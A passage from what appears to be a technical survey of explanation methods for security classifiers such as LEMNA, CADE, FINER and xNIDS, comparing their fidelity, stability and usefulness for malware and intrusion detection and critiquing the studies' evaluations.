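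The design makes XSEC somewhat less accurate. It classified 98.95% of PDFs correctly, compared with 99.85% for a perceptron, and 93.85% of phishing and legitimate websites, compared with 96.10%. On one network attack dataset, XSEC and a recurrent network both scored 99.92%. The share of benign PDFs flagged as malicious rose from 0.10% to 0.70%, even though overall accuracy on PDFs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. An organisation that receives 10,000 harmless PDFs a day would have 70 false alarms instead of 10.

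The comparison includes LEMNA, run from its published code. The table gives the results for PDF malware. Stability is the overlap of the top ten features between two runs, and time is the total for the test set of about 2,000 files.

| Method | Sparsity | Stability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMNA | 0.970 | 0.381 | 2,297 s |
| SHAP | 0.942 | 0.170 | 402 s |
| XSEC | 0.909 | 1.0 | 3.4 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.904 | 1.0 | 10.9 s |
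| Plain gradient | 0.859 | 1.0 | 0.7 s |
| Occlusion | 0.841 | 1.0 | 75 s |
| LIME | 0.785 | 0.116 | 194 s |

LEMNA was the sparsest method and more than three times as stable as LIME, whose overlap of 0.116 is close to the 0.07 expected by chance. LEMNA was also more stable on the phishing data (0.704 against 0.559) and on network intrusions (0.740 against 0.419), though the overlap expected by chance there is about 0.26 because there are fewer than 40 features. LEMNA was by far the slowest method in the table, taking more than a second per file.

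Shreekumar and colleagues also report that LEMNA's explanations were generally less faithful than XSEC's. The comparison may involve different classifiers as well as different explanation methods. XSEC's explanations describe XSEC itself, while in the paper's case study LIME and SHAP explain a separate perceptron. If the fidelity tests used the same setup, part of the difference reflects the classifiers, because a network trained to work from a few masked features should pass such tests more easily than one that relies on many features.

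LEMNA is missing from the results for two datasets with more than two classes, and the stated reason is that it does not support them. The released code may have this limitation, but Guo and colleagues describe how to handle several classes by fitting a separate mixture model to each.

### Why the results for LEMNA conflict

Three studies have now compared LEMNA with LIME on PDFs described by the same 135 features.

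| | Guo and colleagues | Warnecke and colleagues | Shreekumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of the PDF network | 100, 50 and 10 units | 200 and 200 units | a tuned perceptron |
| Feature values | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | rescaled to mean 0, variance 1 |
| LEMNA | original, six components | re-implementation, three components | published code |
| LIME | 500 samples | own version, 500 samples | published code |
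| Removal test | set features to zero, check the label | set features to zero, record the score | randomise features, check the label |
| Outcome | LEMNA far more faithful | LIME more faithful, more stable | LEMNA sparser, more stable |

The number of components probably matters least. Using three components halves the number of parameters to estimate from the same 500 samples, so the change may even have helped LEMNA.

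The size of the network could matter more. The larger PDF network has about 67,000 weights, three and a half times as many as the original, and nobody has checked whether the output near a typical file is equally irregular in both. If the output is smoother in the larger network, a single linear model would approximate it with less error than in the original.

The implementations differ a great deal, and this affects the results. LIME's stability on PDFs was 0.446 in one study and 0.116 in another. LEMNA's sparsity was 0.727 in the re-implementation and 0.970 with the published code. Both differences are larger than the difference between LIME and LEMNA within either study. The published code's higher sparsity may come from the dimension-reduction step described in its documentation, which would exclude most features before the fit, whereas the re-implementation had no penalty that removes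 features.

After rescaling, zero is the average value in the dataset and an absent feature has a negative value, so setting that feature to zero moves the file towards the average document. If LEMNA perturbs the rescaled values, it can therefore learn something about absent features, which it could not do on binary vectors.

The choice of test also makes the results harder to compare, because LIME and LEMNA have an advantage when a test sets features to zero but not when it randomises them. None of this alone explains why LIME did no better than random selection in 2018 but clearly outperformed LEMNA soon afterwards. The most informative experiment would run the original LEMNA code and both versions of LIME on the same network with the same test.

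In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) tested two versions each of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on intrusion detectors, but did not test LEMNA. Their standard version of LIME varies the features with random noise. Their other version of LIME draws the protocol and other discrete values from real traffic and repairs samples that break the rules of networking, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP flags.

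Faithfulness in this study is the correlation between a feature's score and the effect of replacing the feature with its average. The correlation changed sign between the two versions of LIME in five of twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, including all four with a neural network. In six combinations, the standard version returned identical top features on every run, while the other version's overlap averaged 0.575. LIME's perfect repeatability therefore came from how the software drew its samples. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repair together, so their results do not show which change was responsible.

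The ranking of the methods also changed. For the neural networks, integrated gradients scored higher than DeepLIFT in the standard versions (0.57 against 0.51) but lower in the others (0.43 against 0.54). LIME scored lower than integrated gradients in both the standard versions (0.28) and the others (−0.07).

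## What explanations showed about malware and binary code classifiers

Compilers begin functions in a few well-known ways, so an expert can compare the explanations of a function-start detector with rules that programmers use. Explanations of malware detectors are harder to judge, because a feature that counts towards "malicious" may be part of the attack or may merely be common in the malicious files in the dataset.

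### Bytes that mark a function start

Guo and colleagues published LEMNA's explanations for 15 byte sequences. In one of them, 5b 5d c3 55 89 e5, from a program compiled without optimisation (level O0), a function starts at 55. That byte saves the caller's frame pointer, an address that locates a function's working memory, and 89 e5 sets up a new one. LEMNA's explanation matched this standard opening. Since 95% of functions at this level begin with the same three bytes, a detector with near-perfect accuracy almost certainly recognises them. The example therefore serves more to check LEMNA than to reveal something new about the network. At levels O2 and O3, only 30% of functions fit the well-known rules, so analysts can learn more from explanations there.

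The bytes c3 83 ec 1c, the return and stack instruction from the earlier example, occur in two of the cases. In one, the O2 detector correctly marks 83 as a function start, and LEMNA ranks 83 and ec highest. In the other, the O1 detector wrongly marks 83 as a function start because the compiler had put a return in the middle of a function, and LEMNA ranks c3 highest. The two networks seem to use different rules on the same bytes. It is plausible that the O1 detector relies on returns, since 74% of the functions at O1 end with one, which makes a return a good sign that a new function follows. Changing c3 and querying the detector again would show whether the false alarm disappears, but the paper reports such tests only as averages over many sequences.

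Another error makes more sense next to a similar sequence that the same O0 detector classified correctly.

| Bytes | Detector's result | Bytes that LEMNA ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| e9 00 f9 ff ff 31 ed 5e | finds the function start at 31 | ed 5e |
| e9 50 fd ff ff 31 ed 5e | misses the function start at 31 | 50 fd |

In both sequences, e9 begins a jump and the next four bytes give its distance. The bytes 31 ed 5e begin \_start, the routine where a program starts running. Guo and colleagues explain the miss by saying that this jump almost always occurs in the middle of a function. Here it was the last instruction of .plt, a table of jumps to library functions. But that cannot be the whole reason, because a jump also precedes the function start that the detector found, and the printed bytes differ only in the distance. In a standard table of this kind, the last jump leads back to the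 beginning of the table, so the distance depends on how many library functions the program uses, which has no bearing on where \_start begins.

LEMNA highlighted exactly the two bytes that differ, which is good evidence for its explanation, although bytes outside the printed excerpts may differ too. The network may have learned to rely on particular jump distances instead of the bytes 31 ed 5e.

Guo and colleagues count the recognition of 31 ed 5e as new knowledge, since 31 is common inside functions and only the bytes after it identify \_start. The rule could help someone who writes detection rules by hand, but it recognises only one routine, and the study used only programs compiled with gcc. Guo and colleagues chose the 15 cases by grouping identical explanations and picking those they considered most representative, so the cases don't show how often an explanation makes sense to an expert.

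### Retraining on explained errors

Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the detectors.

1. Take a misclassified input and use LEMNA to find the five features most responsible for the error.
2. Make a few copies of the input with random values in those five features, and give them the correct label.
3. Add the copies to the training data and retrain the network for 40 epochs, or passes through the data.

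For the missed \_start, the copies have random bytes in place of 50 fd but keep 31 ed 5e, so the network should learn to ignore the jump distance.

| Detector | Copies per missed case / false alarm | Missed cases, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 5 / 5 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Function starts, O1 | 3 / 4 | 48, 23 | 33, 29 |
| Function starts, O2 | 4 / 5 | 107, 59 | 129, 62 |
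| Function starts, O3 | 2 / 5 | 83, 15 | 41, 39 |
| PDF malware | 6 / 15 | 28, 10 | 13, 5 |

For PDFs, the total number of errors fell from 41 to 15 out of 3,000 files, which raised the accuracy from 98.6% to 99.5%.

The errors used for retraining appear to come from the same test set that produced these scores. The paper counts errors on the test set before and after retraining and describes no other set of misclassified inputs. If so, the new training data for PDFs included $28 \times 6 + 13 \times 15 = 363$ correctly labelled, altered copies of test files. Each copy shares at least 130 of its 135 values with the original. If the random values are 0 or 1 with equal probability, one copy in 32, or about 11 in total, would be an exact duplicate of a test file. A network that memorised the copies would improve on this test, so the lower error counts are not evidence that it would make fewer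 mistakes on new files.

The experiment also lacks a control. The extra training alone might have repaired as many errors, as might copies with five randomly chosen features altered or unaltered copies with the correct label. Guo and colleagues also chose the numbers of copies to balance misses and false alarms. In their sensitivity test on the O2 detector, more copies of missed cases reduced misses but could increase false alarms.

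The procedure can remove known errors without adding as many new ones on the same data, but the results do not show that LEMNA's choice of features was responsible. One could test this by taking errors from one half of the held-out files, retraining separately with LEMNA's features and with random ones, and counting errors on the other half.

### JavaScript and time zones in PDF files

LEMNA's explanations of two errors by a PDF malware detector are easy to follow. The detector classified one malicious file as benign because both of the file's JavaScript counts were zero. The file did contain JavaScript, but the letters "ng" injected into the script kept it from being counted. The detector also flagged a harmless file that used JavaScript.

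Warnecke and colleagues used integrated gradients and found the same dependence in their own PDF detector. They collected the features that most often ranked in the top five and counted how many files of each class had a nonzero value for each feature. Some of the features that counted towards "malicious" were as follows.

| Feature | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| Number of JavaScript elements | 6.0% | 88.0% |
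| Number of actions | 16.4% | 73.8% |
| Number of trailer sections | 89.3% | 97.7% |
| Time zone of the creation date | 85.5% | 99.9% |
| Average position of the page markers | 100% | 100% |

JavaScript dominated the explanations for the PDF malware detector. On a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, a rule that flags every file with JavaScript would be right 91% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the detector. Many PDF attacks use JavaScript, so the feature is relevant, but it is only a means of attack. Warnecke and colleagues call the result unsatisfying because an attacker could avoid JavaScript or disguise it.

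A trailer section helps a PDF reader find the objects in the file and is unrelated to whether the file is malicious. Warnecke and colleagues class this feature as a dataset artefact, along with the number of pages in US letter size. The time zone looks like a stronger artefact. It is zero in 14.5% of benign files but only 0.1% of malicious ones, so a zero is strong evidence in this dataset that a file is harmless. However, an attacker can write any date into a file.

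The page position feature is nonzero in every file. Because the detector receives only zeros and ones, the feature is always 1 and cannot help separate the classes. It probably ranks highly because integrated gradients compares each file with an all-zero baseline, an empty document that lacks the feature. If the network uses this constant input to raise its output for all files, the method attributes the increase to the feature. An odd feature in an explanation is therefore not always a dataset artefact. Comparing the feature's frequency in the two classes is a quick way to check.

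### Permissions and opcodes in Android apps

For malicious apps, explanations of Drebin+, the Android detector built on permissions and function calls, gave high scores to the SEND_SMS permission, the permission to read the phone's state, and a call that reads the SIM card's country. These features fit known malware such as the FakeInstaller family, which makes money by secretly sending text messages to premium-rate numbers. But many legitimate apps also send messages, and the SEND_SMS feature records only that an app asks for the permission. The explanation gives an analyst a reason to look for hidden messages, but it does not show that the app sends any.

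The classifier labelled several benign apps as benign because they use a touchscreen, appear in the app launcher and have internet access. All three features are common in both benign and malicious apps, and Warnecke and colleagues consider the combination an artefact.

DAMD, the convolutional network for raw Android code, reads a sequence of opcodes, the names of instructions without the data they act on, instead of features that a person chose. In every sample of the GoldDream family, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the same sequence, which begins with invoke-virtual, move-result-object and if-eqz. Warnecke and colleagues traced it to the onReceive method, where the malware intercepts incoming text messages and calls, then saves the information and sends it to a server. For two other malware families, the highlighted code belonged to exploits and to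 functions that install the malware permanently.

These explanations led the analysts to malicious code, but the opcodes are ordinary. They call a method, test the result and go through an array, as many harmless programs do. The analysts recognised the malicious behaviour only by reading the surrounding program. DAMD's input does not include which method the code calls, so DAMD cannot have learned that intercepting messages is suspicious. It may have learned to recognise a sequence of opcodes that GoldDream's authors reused. It could then detect further copies of GoldDream, but not a new family that steals messages with different code.

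The explanations for VulDeePecker were less useful. Many of the highlighted tokens were semicolons, brackets and equality signs, which Warnecke and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network overfitted to peculiarities of its training data. The limit of 50 tokens per snippet can also remove code needed to understand a flaw. In one example, the input included a buffer's size but not the rest of the line that created the buffer.

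### Why a sample differs from known families

Malware classifiers become less accurate as attackers change their programs. A network that assigns malware to families must put a file from an unknown family into one of the families it knows, sometimes with high confidence. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced CADE, a separate system that detects such files and explains what is new about them. Three of the researchers had also worked on LEMNA, but CADE explains a distance between files rather than a classifier's decision.

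CADE trains an encoder $g$, a network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers. For two files at distance $d_{ij}$ after compression, part of the training loss is

$$(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\max(0,\ M-d_{ij})^2,$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 0 if the files belong to the same family and 1 otherwise. This pulls files of one family together and pushes different families at least $M$ apart. A new file counts as drifting if it is unusually far from the centre of every family, by a threshold that allows for how widely each family spreads.

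To explain a drifting file $x$, CADE finds the nearest family centre $c$ and the training file $x^c$ closest to that centre. It then searches for a small set of features whose values, if copied from $x^c$ into $x$, would bring $x$ close to the centre:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{m}\Bigl[\bigl\|g\bigl(x\odot(1-m)+x^c\odot m\bigr)-c\bigr\|_2+\lambda R(m)\Bigr].$$

Each entry of $m$ is 1 if CADE copies that feature and 0 if it does not, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $R$ is an elastic net penalty that keeps the set of copied features small. The search adjusts the probability $p_i$ that each feature is in the set. Yang and colleagues chose this design because a drifting file is often so far from any known family that changing a few features does not move it across a decision boundary. Methods that look for such a crossing then get no useful signal.

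In one experiment, CADE was trained on seven Android malware families, with an eighth, FakeDoc, left out. The FakeDoc files were on average 5.36 from the nearest centre. Copying the features CADE selected reduced this distance to 0.07, and 97.6% of the altered files no longer counted as drifting. Copying the same number of features selected by a boundary-based method left the distance at 3.96, and copying random features left it at 5.42. On network traffic from an unfamiliar attack, CADE's features cut the distance from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.4% of the altered samples stopped counting as drifting. This comparison favours CADE because its search minimises the distance that the test measures, but the small effect of random features still shows that the choice of features matters.

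For one FakeDoc file, whose nearest family was GingerMaster, CADE selected 42 of 1,340 features. The file had 27 of these and lacked the other 15. CADE can therefore treat an absent feature as a difference, which LEMNA cannot do when it only switches features off. Many of the selected features involved reading, writing and sending text messages. This agrees with published findings that FakeDoc signs victims up for paid services by text message and GingerMaster usually does not. CADE also selected Bluetooth and Wi-Fi permissions, which Yang and colleagues do not link to any known difference between the families.

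In a test with the security company Blue Hexagon, the explanations showed less clearly how the malware behaved. CADE was trained on 10 families of Windows malware and detected 153 of 160 new families. One of these was Tinba, which attacks banking websites from inside the victim's browser. CADE selected 45 features that set Tinba apart from its nearest family, including a setting for large memory addresses, a common packing tool called UPX and a library that Tinba uses to encrypt text. Most of these features describe how the program was built and packed. They may help to explain why Tinba evades detectors, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but an analyst could not learn from them that Tinba attacks banking sites.

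CADE explains a file by listing the features that separate it from one family, which it represents with a single training file. The list can therefore include harmless differences, such as another advertising library, alongside a new form of theft. CADE's encoder is also separate from the malware classifier, so a feature that makes CADE flag a file as new may have no effect on the classifier's decision.

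*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) uses integrated gradients to explain a drift score for Windows malware and measures whether the highlighted features agree with the drift decision. It separately compares the capabilities and attack techniques of the files on either side of that decision, which comes closer to testing whether the malware now behaves differently.

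Yang and colleagues also ran a retraining experiment, with safeguards that LEMNA's lacked. An Android detector trained on an older collection had an F1 score of only 0.70 on a newer one (F1 combines precision and recall). They split the newer collection in half, used CADE to choose 150 files from one half, added these to the training data with their correct labels, and tested on the other half. The score rose to 0.92, compared with 0.76 when an earlier drift detector chose the files. This gain came from CADE's drift detection rather than its explanations.

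### Training a classifier to suit its explanations

A list of opcodes may be useless to an analyst even if it is faithful to the classifier. In *FINER*, He, Lou and colleagues (2023) used LIME to explain the DAMD classifier's decision about a malicious app with 28,245 opcodes. The top ten opcodes were scattered through the program and gave no idea of what the app did. FINER therefore scores whole functions, which an analyst can read. It also combines several explanation methods and retrains the classifier to make its decisions easier to explain.

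In retraining, FINER first uses the plain gradient to find the most relevant parts of each file that the classifier labels malicious. It then creates three kinds of altered file.

- In correctly detected malware, it replaces the relevant parts with code from benign files and labels the result benign.
- In the same malware, it keeps the relevant parts, replaces other code and labels the result malicious.
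- In false alarms, it replaces either the relevant parts or the rest and labels the result benign.

When the Windows malware detector DR-VGG was trained only on the original files, replacing the 25 functions that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the probability of "malicious" by 0.10 on average. After retraining on additional files along with the original ones, the same test lowered it by 0.19. The gains on DAMD and VulDeePecker were smaller. Retraining also raised the accuracy of all three detectors slightly, by up to 1.6 percentage points. LEMNA, with three mixture components, had the lowest fidelity of six methods on DAMD and VulDeePecker, both before and after retraining.

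This procedure almost guarantees higher fidelity, because it trains the classifier to call a file benign once its top-ranked parts are gone, and the test then removes top-ranked parts and measures how far the output falls. The procedure could even do harm if the gradient at first highlights an artefact. The altered file then still contains the malicious code but is labelled "benign", which trains the classifier to ignore that code and rely on the artefact.

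A second experiment matters more for that reason. Security experts had marked the malicious functions in 13 files from three malware programs, Rbot, Pegasus and Carbanak. He and colleagues measured the probability that a malicious function scores higher than another function from the same file, so chance would give 0.5. Integrated gradients on the original DR-VGG network averaged 0.68 across the files. FINER raised the probability by an average of 44%, but more than a third of that average comes from a single Carbanak file, where the probability rose from 0.28 to 0.84.

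One Pegasus file steals login data from the memory of a Windows security process. Experts had marked 13 of its 81 functions as malicious, and the two functions FINER ranked highest were those that decrypt and dump the data. This is good evidence that an explanation can help an analyst find malicious behaviour, because the experts' labels do not depend on the classifier. But the evaluation covered only three malware programs, so it is uncertain how far the result generalises. Because FINER both retrains the network and combines explanation methods, comparing it with the original network cannot show how much the retraining contributed.

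### Detectors that read programs as graphs

A control-flow graph preserves more of a program's structure than a list of counts does. The 2025 detector by Shokouhinejad and colleagues, the ensemble of three graph networks, obtains these graphs with the program analysis tool angr and classifies 86.1% of its test files correctly. Its explanations score each edge, which represents a possible jump between two blocks of code. In principle, a highlighted path could show an analyst the order in which malicious code runs.

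The explanations had good fidelity in part of the evaluation, but the data give reason to doubt that they reveal malicious behaviour.

| Collection | Class | Files | Average nodes | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DikeDataset | benign | 319 | 9,059 | 15,171 |
| PMML | malicious | 390 | 14,247 | 23,978 |
| BODMAS | malicious | 122 | 63,226 | 66,034 |

All the benign files come from one collection and all the malicious files from two others. Anything that distinguishes the collections, such as the compilers used or the kinds of software included, therefore also predicts the label. The BODMAS graphs are seven times as large as the benign ones and have about 1.0 edges per node instead of 1.7. The networks average over all nodes before classifying a graph, so they may not respond to size directly, but a different mix of code blocks would still affect the average. If a network learned to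 recognise the collection, a faithful explanation would highlight the features it used to do so, and its fidelity score would be just as high.

A simple classifier that uses only node and edge counts would show how well these differences predict a file's label. Testing the ensemble on benign and malicious files from a single new collection would be a stronger check.

The graphs are also too large to read. Even if an explanation kept only 1% of the edges in an average BODMAS graph, an analyst would still have about 660 jumps to inspect. Shokouhinejad and colleagues suggest that analysts could use the highlighted regions to trace malicious execution paths, but they measured only fidelity and left tests with analysts to future work.

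Graphs with more meaningful nodes may be easier to use. Shokouhinejad and colleagues describe GraphShield, a detector that Amer and colleagues published in 2026. It builds graphs from a program's calls to the operating system over time, and its explanations highlight groups of these calls. An analyst can learn more from the name of a call that opens a file or contacts a server than from a jump between two unnamed blocks, though legitimate programs make such calls too.

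## Explaining alerts from intrusion detectors

Unlike a malware classifier, which classifies a single file, an intrusion detector processes a stream of traffic. A packet in that stream can be harmless in itself and suspicious only because of the packets before it. When an attacker scans a machine with several protocols, the packet that triggers the alert uses only one of them, so an explanation of that packet alone leaves out the others.

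Features of network traffic also depend on each other, though not necessarily on their neighbours. The flags in a TCP header are meaningful only if the packet uses TCP. A packet uses either TCP or UDP, but the features for these two protocols may be adjacent. LEMNA's fused lasso would then push their scores closer together, but would not do the same for related fields that are further apart.

Many detectors train only on normal traffic. Kitsune, for example, uses autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, and raises an alert when the reconstruction error is too large. Such a detector has no attack class, so an alert means only that the traffic differs from the training traffic.

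### How xNIDS handles past packets and groups of features

*xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an explanation method for the first two problems. The method is black-box, but it needs a record of the earlier traffic.

1. Run the detector again with only the last $l$ inputs. If the score differs from the original by 0.01 or more, double $l$; otherwise halve it. Stop after at most ten updates, which is enough to reach 1,024 inputs.
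2. Leave out the inputs from one host at a time, then those of one protocol at a time. Drop them for good if the score stays within 0.01 of the original.
3. Create perturbed samples of the inputs that remain, changing recent inputs more often than old ones.
4. Fit a linear model to the detector's scores, with a coefficient for every feature of every remaining input and a penalty that selects features in groups.
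5. Rank the features by their coefficients.

Suppose the detector scores a packet at 0.93 given all the earlier traffic, at 0.70 given the last four packets and at 0.925 given the last eight. Eight packets are then enough. The search only doubles or halves the length, so it finds the required length to within a factor of two, and step 2 removes some of the excess.

Step 3 selects input $i$ with probability $p_i = D(i)/\sum_j D(j)$, where the weight $D(i)$ falls with the age of the input. If three past inputs have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the newest has a 57% chance of being selected. This suits a network in which older inputs gradually lose influence, but the evidence of a slow scan may be in old packets. Wei and colleagues allow equal weights for such cases, although the user would have to suspect a slow attack beforehand.

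The penalty in step 4 is the sparse group lasso. xNIDS minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\beta z_i)^2 + (1-\alpha)\lambda\sum_{q}\sqrt{p_q}\,\|\beta_q\|_2 + \alpha\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|,$$

where $z_i$ is a perturbed sample, $y_i$ the detector's score for it, $\beta_q$ the coefficients of group $q$, and $p_q$ the number of features in that group. The norm $\|\beta_q\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the setting in the paper, nearly all the penalty falls on groups.

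If a group contains two TCP fields and the first has a coefficient of 0.4, giving the second a coefficient of 0.1 raises the group's penalty term $\sqrt{2}\,\|\beta_q\|_2$ by only 0.017. The same coefficient would add 0.1 if the second field formed its own group. Once one field is in the explanation, a related field can therefore enter with little added penalty, wherever the two are in the vector and even if their coefficients differ.

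xNIDS takes over the detector's own groups if they are known, as Kitsune sorts its features into groups before processing them. Otherwise it clusters correlated features. If it has neither the groups nor suitable data, each feature becomes its own group and the method reduces to an ordinary lasso.

xNIDS uses a single linear model as its surrogate, not the mixture that the LEMNA paper considers necessary. Its groups, like LEMNA's tied coefficients, add up separate effects and do not represent interactions.

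### xNIDS against LEMNA and four other methods

Wei and colleagues tested xNIDS on four detectors. Kitsune describes traffic with 115 features, 23 for each of five time windows. ODDS is a recurrent network that detects bots from sequences of 30 web requests with five features each. RNN-IDS, another recurrent network, and AE-IDS, which uses an autoencoder, used the NSL-KDD dataset of network connections.

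The fidelity columns below give the area under the descriptive accuracy curve, where lower is better. Sparsity and stability are averages over the four detectors, and higher is better.

| Method | Kitsune | ODDS | RNN-IDS | AE-IDS | Sparsity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xNIDS | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.430 | 0.331 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| LRP | 0.409 | 0.427 | 0.507 | 0.438 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| LIME | 0.509 | 0.531 | 0.770 | 0.521 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
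| SHAP | 0.643 | 0.578 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.608 | 0.618 | 0.690 | 0.623 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| LEMNA | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.525 | 0.748 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

LEMNA came last on three of the four detectors, but its settings put it at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues used the tight fused lasso limit that LEMNA's designers had chosen for code, reasoning that network features are not independent. But they also argue that neighbouring network features need not contribute alike, which is a reason to use the loose limit chosen for PDF files. The tight limit could explain LEMNA's low sparsity.

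The fidelity test also resembles xNIDS's own sampling. For anomalous traffic, the test sets the top-ranked features to zero. For benign traffic, it replaces them with values from the nearest anomaly, because zeros turned at most 8.4% of benign samples into anomalies, compared with at least 21.8% for replacement. xNIDS uses such replacements when it explains benign traffic, but LIME and LEMNA, as usually implemented, do not. The study also has no random baseline, so some of the benign samples might have become anomalies no matter which features were replaced.

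The case for using past inputs is stronger, because the current input alone did not contain enough information for a usable explanation of 26% to 36% of the anomalies, depending on the dataset. None of the other five methods considered earlier inputs. The paper does not report results for xNIDS without past inputs or without groups, so it is unclear how much each contributed to xNIDS's lead over them.

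In the original study, xNIDS generated more than 90% of its explanations in less than 600 milliseconds each. But in the XSEC benchmark by Shreekumar and colleagues, xNIDS took about two hours to explain the network test set, nearly seven times as long as LEMNA.

### From an explanation to a blocking rule

xNIDS can also turn its explanation into a firewall rule. In one example, the important features are TCP, the SYN flag that opens a TCP connection, and an IP address. xNIDS then counts how many of the relevant packets share an address, a protocol or a port. The counts are 12, 9 and 9, so the attack seems to come from one host. Because the explanation contains only one protocol, the rule initially covers just the suspicious flow. If a protocol or port had the highest count, xNIDS would assume that several hosts were involved.

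The network operator chooses how much traffic to block. A "passive" strategy blocks only flows, an "aggressive" one blocks whole hosts, and an "assertive" one keeps the scope that xNIDS inferred. In the example, the operator has chosen the aggressive strategy, so the final rule drops all traffic from that address for 600 seconds. A whitelist exempts critical services.

Averaged over five types of attack, the passive strategy blocked 74.28% of malicious traffic and 0.32% of benign traffic. The assertive strategy blocked 95.72% of malicious traffic and 1.46% of benign traffic. The aggressive strategy blocked slightly more malicious traffic, 97.34%, but also a lot of benign traffic from infected machines.

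These rates are weak evidence that the explanations are right. An alert already comes with the packet's address, protocol and port, and a rule built from those fields alone might block about as much. Wei and colleagues compared xNIDS with FIRMA, an older system that blocks hosts, but not with a rule that drops the flow that triggered the alert.

They also used the explanations to reduce errors. In one group of 137,583 false alarms, infected machines were sending harmless traffic alongside an attack. Narrower rules blocked the SYN packets and let the harmless traffic through, which cut the number of wrongly blocked samples from 136,425 to zero, although the detector still raised the same false alarms. In another group, unfamiliar but benign traffic had caused 35,676 false alarms, and retraining the detector reduced them to 1,192. As in LEMNA's repair experiment, they did not include a control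 with randomly chosen features.

### Comparing an anomaly with normal traffic

For a detector trained only on normal traffic, a natural question is what would have to change for the alert to disappear. DeepAID, which Han, Wang and colleagues published in 2021, answers it by searching for a normal reference $x^*$ close to the anomaly $x$. The differences between the two are the explanation. If $e(x)$ is the reconstruction error and $\tau$ the threshold for an alert, a simplified version of the search is

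$$\min_{x^*}\ \|x^*-x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad e(x^*)\le\tau,$$

with a preference for changing few features. This needs no examples of attacks. It also avoids a baseline of zero, which may itself be abnormal.

Suppose a detector has learned that a server sends about as many replies as it receives requests, and it raises an alert when its error, the difference between the two counts, exceeds 10. A flow with 100 requests and 2 replies has an error of 98. Lowering the requests to 12 or raising the replies to 90 would make the flow normal. These two reference flows are equally close to the original, but the first suggests a flood of requests and the second a server that has stopped answering. The detector has only learned that the counts should match, so an explanation based on a single reference can look more definite than it is.

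Bhusal and colleagues applied DeepAID to the system-log detector from their study, which predicts each event from the ten before it. In one case, the eleventh event was an exception in a component that handles data packets. DeepAID's reference kept the first ten events and replaced the exception with "Verification succeeded". The relevance methods instead scored the ten earlier events, and the scores differed between methods. DeepAID's explanation is easier to act on, but it does not show which earlier events made the exception improbable.

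Wei and colleagues object that DeepAID treats features as independent and explains only the neural part of Kitsune. The second objection matters more because Kitsune's features are running statistics over many packets, so a reference that alters one of them may not correspond to any possible traffic. Their experiments did not include DeepAID, though, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

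Testers can check explanations of an anomaly detector's alerts against a known answer by deliberately disturbing a feature and seeing how highly the explanation ranks it. Lanvin (2024) applies this test to SHAP and to scores designed for autoencoders. Real attacks usually disturb several related features at once, which makes them harder to explain.

### Conflicting explanations and analysts' concepts

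Kumar and Thing (2024) applied SHAP and a newer method, TRUSTEE, to four deep-learning intrusion detectors. TRUSTEE fits a decision tree that imitates the detector, so it gives a global explanation. The two methods gave conflicting explanations for most of the detectors.

The two explanations can conflict without either being wrong. If two features are strongly correlated, a tree can split on one and never use the other, while SHAP may divide the attribution between them. A developer who relied on the tree alone could conclude that the detector ignores the second feature. Changing each feature separately and querying the detector would show whether it responds to each one.

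Analysts also have to translate feature scores into the terms they work with. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework for doing this. A forensic module first isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alert. A second module scores features and groups of features, and a third translates the result into concepts that analysts use.

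Unlike xNIDS, EXP-SEC lets groups overlap and gives some groups more weight than others. A port number, for instance, belongs both with the other TCP fields and with the address of the machine that uses it, but in xNIDS it has to go into one group or the other.

EXP-SEC outperformed xNIDS on metrics for groups and their overlap, and performed about the same on descriptive accuracy, sparsity and stability. The new grouping therefore did not noticeably improve the ranking of individual features. Its value depends on whether analysts understand an alert better when the explanation uses their own terms, which none of these metrics measures.

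### A time-to-live value that gives the dataset away

Even an explanation in familiar terms can point to an irrelevant feature. Every IP packet carries a time to live (TTL), a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets do not circulate forever. Shreekumar and colleagues found that the minimum TTL of a flow strongly indicated its class in their network intrusion data. Most benign flows had a minimum TTL of 31, whereas malicious flows often had higher values, such as 254.

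Both numbers are one below common starting values, 32 and 255. They probably differ because the benign and malicious traffic came from machines with different settings, each one router away from the point of measurement. An attacker can choose the starting value, so a TTL of 254 is not a general sign of an attack. Shreekumar and colleagues call the finding specific to this dataset.

XSEC, the self-explaining classifier by Shreekumar and colleagues, ranked the TTL among the top three features for one benign and one malicious flow. For a separate perceptron that also classified both flows correctly, LIME ranked the TTL 10th and 31st, and SHAP ranked it 8th and 10th. Shreekumar and colleagues present XSEC's higher ranking as an advantage because the TTL separates the classes. But the perceptron may depend less on the TTL. If so, the low ranks are correct, and the perceptron may be the safer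 detector on another network.

Two of XSEC's errors fit this reading. It flagged a benign flow with a TTL of 254 and missed a malicious flow with a low TTL, which the paper gives as 31 in one column and 0 in another. Here the explanations help a developer see what to fix. Removing TTL and retraining would show how much of the detector's 99.15% accuracy depends on it.

### Do explanations help analysts?

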